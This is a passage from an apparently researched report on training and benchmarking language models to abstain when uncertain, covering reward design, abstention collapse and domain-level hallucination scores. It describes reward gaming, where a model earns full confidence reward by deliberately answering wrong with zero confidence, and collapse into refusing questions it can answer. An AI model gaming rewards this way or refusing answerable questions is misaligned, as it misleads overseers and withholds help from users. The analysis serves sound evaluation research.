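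Part of the difference may come from a lower threshold. Suppose the other seven responses in a group of eight are all answers, each with probability p of being right. An abstention earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, so under KARL's reward abstaining pays when

(1 − p)⁷ > p, that is, when p is below about 0.2.

Before normalisation, the reward therefore favours answering a question that the model gets right only one time in four. This encourages the model to explore its knowledge, but also to guess.

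Training can also remove abstention permanently. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage could not reverse this, because the model never produced an "I don't know" to reward.

### Why the anchor can fail

Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model answered most questions, this penalty should pull an over-cautious model back towards answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that it can fail to do so.

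Let *a* be the probability of answering, written as σ(v), where training adjusts the number v and σ converts it into a probability. Let v₀ be its starting value, p the probability that an answer is right, L the penalty for an error and β the strength of the anchor. Then

push from the reward = a(1 − a) × [p(1 + L) − L]

pull of the anchor = a(1 − a) × β(v₀ − v).

The factor a(1 − a) appears in both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. As the model stops answering, the pull that should move it back toward answering weakens along with the reward signal.

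This is not enough to cause a collapse. If every question had its own v, the push and the pull would balance separately for each question, and with a weak anchor the model would answer the questions worth answering. Che and colleagues' proof also requires that answering everything loses points on average, and that the questions share the few internal settings that control abstention, so that a push on one question moves the others.

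With a penalty of 3, answering gains an average of 0.2 points per question in domain A and loses 2.2 in domain B. If one setting controls whether the model answers in both domains, the losses in B outweigh the gains in A. The model may then stop answering in A too, even though answering there gains points. This approach is cruder than a category rule because it treats all questions as one category.

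Che and colleagues also derive how fast the collapse happens. The average reward starts below zero, and its distance from zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. A developer who watches only the reward would therefore see steady improvement as the model stopped answering.

Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, with a reward for saying "I don't know". In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 easy questions kept out of training fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates, though the model still got 94–97% of them right when forced to answer.

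In a control experiment, the researchers removed only the reward signal from the hard questions. The median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, both the reward signal and the anchor's pull were nearly zero.

One run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates. It recovered after more than 6,000 updates, when its median probability of answering easy questions returned to 1.0 and the mean reached 0.65. Collapse can therefore be temporary, but it may last longer than a developer is willing to train.

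GRPO's reward normalisation can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. If a group contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. A right answer in the same position has an advantage of +2.65. When answers are rare, training therefore behaves as if the penalty were always 1. With a penalty of 9, the model should answer only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right, but the updates push it to answer a question that it has a 70% chance of getting right, even though answering loses 2 points on average.

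Successful runs such as TruthRL's do not refute this account. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL used a penalty of 1, so the normalisation did not change its threshold. Retrieved documents may also have made the questions easy enough that answering all of them did not lose points.

The second explanation cannot explain all the evidence. Without documents, the TruthRL models that learned to answer everything gave more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG, so answering everything lost points. Yet with the ternary reward, Llama answered 55% of the questions and Qwen 34%. Large models may have enough separate internal signals to avoid shifting toward answering or refusing on all questions at once. The collapse experiments also forced the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first word, and used training data chosen so that answering everything would not gain points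 overall.

Gao and colleagues' results fit the theory better. Training for accuracy alone raised Llama's share of right answers on NQ to 56.3%, high enough that answering every question would earn a positive net reward, but raised Qwen's to only 37.0%. When trained with the ternary reward, Llama declined 54% of NQ questions and Qwen declined 83%. Two models are too few to establish a pattern.

### Training a separate judge

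Terven and colleagues trained a component to judge Qwen3-14B's answers. The original model always proposes an answer, and the component decides whether to show it. The component learns from every proposed answer, including those it would withhold, so withholding answers does not stop it from learning.

Terven and colleagues compared this selector with four kinds of reinforcement learning. All four used a ternary reward and a prompt that stated the threshold. They differed in how many responses they compared, whether the model saw each question at one threshold or several, and whether the reward followed the stated threshold. None of these changes gave a consistent gain across three training runs.

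Reinforcement learning worked better than prompting the original model. On TriviaQA, coverage fell from 79.4% to between 27.5% and 46.3%, and selective risk fell from 42.9% to between 22.1% and 31.0%. But the best version scored only 0.009 points per question, barely more than it would have scored by declining them all.

The selector scored 0.042. It also had higher coverage than the best reinforcement-learning version (30.9% versus 27.6%) and lower selective risk (14.5% versus 22.1%). The selector trained on about four times as many questions, but each run took roughly a third of the time.

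The reinforcement-learning models also made little use of the stated threshold. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage on TriviaQA by 2.0 percentage points when the reward followed the threshold and by 2.2 when the reward ignored it. If a group contains only answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged, so the model can learn what the threshold means only from groups that mix answers with abstentions.

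On NQ-Open, every trained method scored below always abstaining. The selector still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.648 for the original model's confidence. But it was calibrated on TriviaQA, where the original model was right much more often, and its estimate of the overall success rate did not transfer to NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.65, only 54% of the answers it released were right.

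Strict grading made these results look worse than they were. Answers counted as correct only if they matched a reference after minor clean-up. In a check of 150 responses, chosen to cover different cases, a human reviewer with AI assistance found that 40 responses marked wrong were right. Correcting those labels brought the selector's NQ-Open score close to zero but not above it. The reinforcement-learning models had also trained on such labels, so the training penalised some right answers.

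### Rewarding stated confidence

Another way to keep the training signal is to make the model answer every question and report its confidence, then apply the threshold after training. For this to work, the reward should be highest when the reported confidence equals the true probability of being right. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule. One example is the Brier reward,

1 − (Y − c)²,

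where c is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Category-level confidence earns much of this reward too. Reporting 80% confidence in domain A and 20% in domain B earns an average of 0.84 points per question, compared with 1 for knowing exactly which questions the model can answer. But higher confidence on known questions still earns more. When the model answers a known question in B, it earns 0.36 by reporting 20% confidence and would earn 0.51 by reporting 30%. A model that can tell known questions from the rest can therefore learn to report higher confidence on them.

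The Brier reward can also be gamed. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence has an expected reward of 0.79, but it earns 1 if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0%. Che and colleagues show that the reward favours lower accuracy whenever the model is right less than half the time. To prevent this, they add a separate reward for being right, with a weight greater than 1, because at exactly 1 a model that is always wrong and reports 0% initially gets no incentive to improve.

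Wei and colleagues list the reward formulas of three earlier methods that train confidence. RLCR gives correctness and the Brier penalty equal weight, which is the borderline case. The formulas they give for SaySelf and Rewarding Doubt contain only a confidence score. Under these two formulas, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn the maximum reward, but this does not show that either method produced such answers.

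Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same mixture of questions, using the Brier reward and a correctness reward with a weight of 2. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. In one run with the 7-billion-parameter model, coverage reached 98%. A probe on the model's hidden state produced the confidence score, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would state that confidence in words or use it to decline. The researchers also didn't compare the probe with a question-only predictor, so the probe's success may partly come from recognising hard types of question.

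A confidence reward doesn't have to be a proper scoring rule. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, sample ten answers to each question and group those with the same meaning. The model says "sure" or "unsure" after each answer. It earns the confidence reward for "sure" if that answer's group contains at least five of the ten answers, and for "unsure" otherwise.

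This rewards a model for reporting whether its answers are consistent, so a model that consistently gives a wrong answer earns the reward by calling it "sure". It could even earn more by giving the same wrong answer to every question, so An and Xu also reward correct answers.

They trained Llama 3 8B on ParaRel and counted "unsure" as an abstention. As with GeoDe, the score rewards keeping right answers and abstaining on the rest, and a perfect score is 100.

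| Training on ParaRel | ParaRel | TriviaQA | NQ | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, one uncertainty score per question | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, agreement for each answer | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |

R-Tuning did best on ParaRel and worst on the other sets. This resembles Yax and colleagues' finding that trained confidence follows accuracy only near the training data. ParaRel is also the set where a question's wording best predicts errors, so R-Tuning may have taught the model which kinds of fact to doubt. But the training methods differ in other ways too, and the middle row suggests that much of the improvement on new sets came from reinforcement learning.

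### Refusals within each domain

Wei, Gao, Terven and their colleagues report their main results by question set. This separates trivia from biomedicine but does not show whether a model can tell questions whose answers it knows from those it doesn't within a single subject. *Abstain-R1* comes closer, because it reports refusals of both answerable and unanswerable questions in each of eight domains.

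Most of its unanswerable questions lack necessary information or rest on a false premise. For example, one asks for the value of x² + y without defining y. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on examples from all eight domains, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. On an unanswerable problem, the model receives a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. On an answerable one, it receives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for "I don't know".

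This reward does not teach the model to admit that it lacks the knowledge to answer, because if the model can see that a problem has an answer, even a hopeless guess scores better than abstaining. The −1 penalty limits over-abstention. Without it, the model declined 36.2% of answerable questions instead of 20.4%, and answered fewer correctly.

| Domain | Answerable questions declined, before → after | Unanswerable questions declined, before → after | Accuracy on answerable questions, before → after |
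|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.5% → 0.4% | 6.4% → 68.6% | 46.6% → 71.2% |
| Social bias | 34% → 21% | 10% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Biology | 34% → 25% | 20% → 82% | 55% → 67% |
| Reading comprehension | 23.5% → 29% | 2.5% → 76% | 52.5% → 54% |
| Medicine | 5% → 11% | 0% → 53% | 39% → 43% |
| Fact-checking | 47% → 50% | 12% → 73% | 28% → 24.5% |
| Ethics | 0% → 8% | 8% → 31% | 95% → 87% |
| World knowledge | 21.5% → 39% | 20.5% → 58.5% | 42.5% → 37% |

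In *Abstain-R1*, accuracy on answerable questions rose most in mathematics, the subject closest to the reward used in training, with a gain of 24.6 percentage points. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose more in social bias and reading comprehension than in mathematics, although the paper describes the gains as largest in mathematics. The earlier fine-tuning covered all eight domains, so the table can't show whether caution learned from mathematics spread to the others.

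Before training, the model declined answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones in six of the eight domains. After training, it declined unanswerable questions more often in every domain. Declining whole domains could not produce this difference between questions in the same domain. But much of the improvement could come from the model reading better.

The separation between answerable and unanswerable questions was weakest in world knowledge. There, the model declined 38 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined 17.5 points more of the answerable ones, and its accuracy fell. Much of the change looks like general caution about factual questions.

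A separate test on Carnatic music, a specialised subject absent from both stages of training, gave an even weaker result. The share of unanswerable questions the model declined rose from 39.7% before training to 45.5% after, while the share of answerable ones rose from 35.4% to 38.9%. The model had become slightly more likely to decline any question on the subject, but hardly any better at choosing which ones to decline.

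## Measuring honesty domain by domain

Developers compare their models on public benchmarks, so how benchmarks score "I don't know" influences what they train models to do. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring is why models still make up facts after training meant to stop it.

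### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Under this grading the answer threshold is zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. For example, the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A model that guesses birthdays at random gets about 3 in 1,000 right. It will rank above a model that declines all 1,000 questions, despite giving about 997 false answers.

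Kalai and colleagues doubt that more benchmarks that test for made-up facts would solve this. A model that abstains when uncertain will keep scoring lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses, as long as the main benchmarks use right-or-wrong grading. They want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already use.

Their theory also gives a reason to expect base models, which have only learned to continue text, to have different error rates in different domains. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a base model can't work one out from others it has seen. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that it will make up at least 20% of birthdays. Spelling does follow patterns, so errors there are rarer. Domains full of dates, case names and version numbers should be harder, for the same reason birthdays are. Later training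 can still teach a model to decline such questions, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says made-up answers are not inevitable.

Kalai and colleagues propose in a 2026 *Nature* paper that benchmarks use an open rubric, where the prompt includes the scoring rule. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point and an error lose 3, which makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers at 60% confidence may have misjudged its knowledge or may have assumed a smaller penalty.

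*Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the guide to the code, describes the paper's experiments. Four leading models each answer all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under several instructions about abstaining, and the code then resamples the questions to test whether differences in the results could be due to chance.

Keeping the questions the same isolates the effect of the instruction but doesn't show whether the model becomes more selective or just more cautious. Because SimpleQA labels its questions by topic, researchers could rerun the code and check whether the answers a model still gives become more accurate within each topic.

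### Six domains and 42 topics

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, penalises errors and reports scores by domain. Its first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. The researchers also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure they were hard enough.

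The models answer without search or other tools, and another model grades their replies. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The grader counts "24.8" as right, "25" as partly right, "28.0" as wrong and "I'm not certain" as declining. If R, P, W and D are the numbers of right, partly right, wrong and declined questions, then

index = 100 × (R − W) / (R + P + W + D)

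hallucination rate = W / (P + W + D).

The index is the average score with a penalty of 1, multiplied by 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right. It is easy to confuse with selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, but the two can differ widely. The results are from November 2025 and are given per 100 questions. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures, and the selective risk leaves out partly right answers.

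| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Selective risk | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 49% | 46% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 64% | 50% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 81% | 56% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26% | 58% | −6 |

Jackson and colleagues class Claude 4.5 Haiku among the more reliable models because of its low hallucination rate. The rate was low because Haiku declined most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. When it did answer, it was wrong more than half the time, about as often as GPT-5, whose hallucination rate was three times as high.

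At that time, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues advise choosing a model by its score in the relevant domain, which is reasonable for a user who minds an error about as much as they value a right answer. But a model can lead a domain because it knows more, because it is better at choosing which questions to answer, or because its confidence threshold for answering happens to suit a penalty of 1 for errors.

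Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues point out that even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest reducing the penalty for a wrong answer to 0.5, which would give a model that answers everything and gets half right a score of 25 instead of 0. Answering would then raise a model's expected score whenever it had more than a 33% chance of being right, down from 50%, so the index would suit users who are less bothered by errors.

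The prompt says that admitting a lack of knowledge is better than answering wrongly, but not by how much, so the threshold is unclear and this is not an open rubric. The prompt also names the topic and category before each question, so a model with a category rule would not need to recognise the subject from the question. Researchers could test for such a rule by removing the label or replacing it with another topic's. If the model's refusals changed but it was just as accurate when it had to answer, the label itself would be affecting the decision.

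### High accuracy and a high hallucination rate

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped the questions that had become too easy and so lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its highest effort setting, with 79% accuracy and an index of 67. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 57%.

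The most accurate model makes something up more than half the time when it fails to give the right answer. But only about 13% of its answers are wrong, because it misses few questions.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives the more exact figure and describes it as the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. If Carbon's accuracy were exactly 45%, it would give about 2.3 wrong answers per 100 questions. Which of the two models is better would then depend on the penalty:

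| Penalty for an error | Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, at 45% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 43 |
| 3 | 43 | 38 |
| 9 | −29 | 24 |

At higher accuracy, Carbon would overtake Fable at a smaller penalty. The calculation assumes that knowing the penalty wouldn't change either model's behavior, but Fable might decline more questions if told in the prompt that an error loses 9 points.

LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the lowest rate after two Gemini models, at 8%. MiniCPM5-1B, another very small model, had the lowest rate in earlier results from Artificial Analysis, at 1%. Such a model can hold few of the facts the benchmark tests, so it probably declined nearly every question.

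A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing which questions it can answer. Suppose a model would get half of the questions right if it answered them all, but declines 90% of them at random. Out of 100 questions, it gets 5 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 90. Its hallucination rate is the 5 wrong answers divided by the 95 questions it didn't get right, or about 5%, although half of its answers are wrong.

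Changes between successive models are just as hard to interpret. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the earlier version of the benchmark. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. That 9-point rise in the hallucination rate amounts to only 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions (from 22.0 to 23.8). Because right answers also rose by 1.8, the index did not change. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.1 would have scored slightly lower than Fable 5, and both would have scored below zero.

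These scores also come from more than one model. In the company's tests, a safety system passed some requests sent to Fable 5.1 on to a Claude Opus model, which produced about 4% of the text across a wider set of benchmarks. If such requests are concentrated in health or software security, the scores in those domains may partly reflect the Claude Opus model's answers.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Astra must therefore have given at least 44% fewer wrong answers than Sol. More caution can't add right answers, so something else also changed, but it may have been Astra's knowledge and not its judgment of its own answers.

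Suppose Sol got 55% of the questions right and Astra 59%. Leaving aside partly right answers, Astra then got about 21% wrong and declined about 20%. If Astra would have got 74% right when made to answer every question, it could have reached the same result by declining at random. If it would have got only 60% right, nearly all the questions it declined were ones it would have got wrong. The published figures don't distinguish between these cases.

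### What system cards report

Some system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests, now report errors separately from abstentions. Anthropic reports that on factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower.

A lower threshold would produce this pattern. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, a penalty of 1, then fewer than half of the additional answers were right, and giving them slightly lowered the score. But we can't tell from the totals whether Mythos 5.1 became less cautious in every subject or only in some. A model that gained knowledge in science and started guessing about history could produce the same totals.

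*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists three benchmarks for made-up facts, all run without search or other tools. Using several benchmarks reduces the risk that one odd set of questions determines the result. A breakdown by subject is still needed, because each benchmark may mix many subjects.

Another common figure is accuracy on attempted questions, which equals 1 minus selective risk. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions it attempted and 55.7% of all questions. The article attributes the difference to the 13% of questions on which GPT-5 was uncertain and declined to answer.

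The explanation is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 declined the right questions. The overall figure counts every declined question as not right, so it equals accuracy on attempted questions multiplied by the share of questions attempted. A model that declined 13% of questions at random would show the same gap. To tell whether declining helped, the researchers would need to know how GPT-5 would have done on the questions it declined. If it would have got about 64% of those right too, its refusals were no better than random.

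### One set of scores, three explanations

Domain scores can mislead even when the benchmark separates errors from abstentions. In the example of domains A and B, a model following the category rule has a hallucination rate of 100% in A, because it declines none of the 20 questions it doesn't get right and answers them all wrongly. In B, its rate is 0% because it declines every question. A reader who took the rate as a measure of honesty would trust the model less in A, even though it knows that domain better.

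Reporting separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and declined questions for each domain would prevent this misreading, but not a more basic one. Suppose three models each get 30 questions right and 10 wrong in a domain of 100, and decline the other 60. They have the same accuracy (30%), hallucination rate (14%), selective risk (25%) and index (20), but may still differ in what they know and how they choose which questions to answer. In the table, a known question is one the model would get right if it had to answer.

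| Model | Known questions, of 100 | Known questions, of the 60 declined | Answered, of known / unknown questions | AUROC of its decisions | Index if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 75 | 45 | 40% / 40% | 0.50 | 50 |
| Y | 50 | 20 | 60% / 20% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Z | 35 | 5 | 86% / 15% | 0.85 | −30 |

X can answer the most questions correctly, but it declines at random, and at a penalty of 1 it should answer everything. Z can answer the fewest correctly, but it tends to decline the ones it would get wrong. Telling X to be less cautious would help users, while the same instruction would make Z worse. A developer can't tell from the usual domain scores which of the two they have.

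Two models with equal knowledge and equally informative confidence can still score differently if one answers when it is at least 50% confident and the other only when it is at least 80% confident. The higher threshold may suit a domain where errors do serious harm and still lower the index.

### Making the model answer

Researchers can separate what a model knows from its decision to decline by asking every question twice, as Kumaran and colleagues did. In the first stage the model must answer, and in the second it may decline. Each stage needs a fresh conversation so that the model doesn't stick to an earlier "I don't know" or treat its earlier answer as evidence. The first stage needs several samples per question, since a single right answer may be a lucky guess. Some models will decline even when told to answer, and researchers should report how often this happens instead of counting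 those replies as errors.

The share of right answers in the first stage measures a model's knowledge of the domain. It can differ greatly from the share the model gets right when it may decline. For instance, after the collapse in Che and colleagues' experiments, a benchmark that let the models decline would have recorded almost no knowledge of easy questions that they could still answer.

The two stages also give two measures of discrimination within each domain. The AUROC of first-stage confidence shows how much information about individual answers is available. The second-stage decisions show how much of it the model uses. Treating each decision as a score of 1 for answering and 0 for declining gives

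AUROC = (1 + share of known questions answered − share of unknown questions answered) / 2.

This is how the table gives 0.50 for X and 0.85 for Z. If a model's AUROC were 0.85 for its confidence but only 0.55 for its decisions, the developer should work on how the model uses its confidence, not on the confidence itself.

Such measurements need many questions. With an AUROC of 0.7 and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 1,000 questions give a margin of error of about ±0.03. With 143 questions, the average for each of AA-Omniscience's original 42 topics, the margin is about ±0.09. Separate values for the 42 topics would be mostly noise, so it is better to start with the broader domains.

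### Separating the topic from the individual question

An AUROC above 0.5 within a domain can still come from narrower categories, such as recent court cases within law. To check this, researchers can train a question-only predictor on some of the domain's first-stage results and use it to estimate the model's chance of answering the other questions correctly.

The researchers can then group questions with similar estimates. Suppose the predictor gives each of 100 legal questions a 30% to 40% chance of a correct answer, and the model gets 35 right and 65 wrong when it must answer. If the model can abstain, a rule based only on the features the predictor uses would answer about equal shares of the 35 and the 65. If the model instead answers 25 of the 35 and 10 of the 65, its choices reflect information that the predictor lacks. This comparison avoids the problems of subtracting one AUROC from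 another, but features of the wording that the predictor misses might still explain some of the difference.

Pairs of questions provide a more direct test. Each pair contains one question that the model consistently gets right in the first stage and one that it consistently gets wrong. The two should match in topic, type of answer and the fame of their subjects. The closest match is two questions about the same person, such as where Lincoln was born and who his barber was, if the model knows only one of the answers.

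Suppose that in 100 pairs, the model answers only the known question in 40, only the unknown one in 10, and treats both alike in the other 50. A model following a strict category rule would treat both alike in all 100. A model that declined half of all questions at random would answer only the known question in about 25 pairs and only the unknown one in about 25. The model in this example answers only the known question in 30 more pairs than it answers only the unknown one, which shows that it responds to something about the individual question.

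The unknown questions must include some on which the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Otherwise a model that declines whenever its answers vary would appear to detect all its errors. The test also leaves out questions that the model gets right only sometimes, so it can't show whether the model sets its threshold for answering well.

### Estimating the threshold

To estimate the threshold in a domain, researchers can relate the model's decision in the second stage to its confidence in the first:

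P(decline) = σ(α − β × confidence)

The function σ is the same as in Kumaran and colleagues' regression. The estimated threshold is α/β, the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or decline. The slope β shows how sharply the decision changes around that point. If β is 10 in both history and medicine, but α is 5 in history and 8 in medicine, the thresholds are 50% and 80%.

The researchers must first calibrate confidence separately in each domain. If the model gets only 60% of medical questions right when it reports 80% confidence, its apparent threshold of 80% is really about 60%. Without this step, overconfidence in medicine would look like a policy of caution. If β is close to zero, as it would be for a model that declines at random, the estimated threshold is meaningless.

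A single estimate doesn't explain why a threshold is high, but repeating the test with several stated penalties can help. Each penalty should produce the same threshold in every domain, because the prompt sets the same penalty for errors in all of them. If the penalty is 1 and the model still answers history questions at 50% confidence but medical ones only at 80%, the extra caution about medicine comes from the model rather than the prompt.

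Accuracy on the questions a model answers should also rise with the penalty. Researchers should test several wordings, since Moon's models were very sensitive to the prompt. A model that adjusts its threshold to the penalty under one wording but not another has not learned a general rule about stakes.

### What existing evaluations include

Researchers have already tried most of these measurements, but in separate studies:

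| Measurement | Existing example | What the example lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Scores by domain with a penalty for errors | AA-Omniscience | Forced answers and a stated penalty |
| Answers before the model may decline | Kumaran and colleagues | Results for each domain |
| AUROC within each domain | *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* | Enough errors in each domain for precise results |
| Question-only predictor | Seo and colleagues | A test of the model's own refusals |
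| Estimated threshold | Kumaran and colleagues | An estimate for each domain |
| Thresholds stated in the prompt | Moon | Larger models |
| Closely matched questions | Son and colleagues | Ordinary facts that the model does or doesn't know |

Other benchmarks cover narrower parts of the problem. *DECLINECRAFT* contains questions about only one game, so the subject stays constant. *AbstentionBench* covers many kinds of question but mostly tests whether a model detects that no answer exists.

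AA-Omniscience would be the easiest to extend, because it already has the questions, the grader and the domains. A second run without the invitation to decline would show how much each model knows, but would roughly double the cost. The current results page colours each domain from the best model to the worst, which helps readers choose between models but does not show how reliable even the best one is. Publishing the counts of right, partly right and wrong answers and of declined questions for each domain would cost nothing more.

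Outside researchers can't easily measure honesty in each domain. The company published only 10% of the original questions, to keep developers from training on the rest, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this public set is too small to give reliable results for individual domains.
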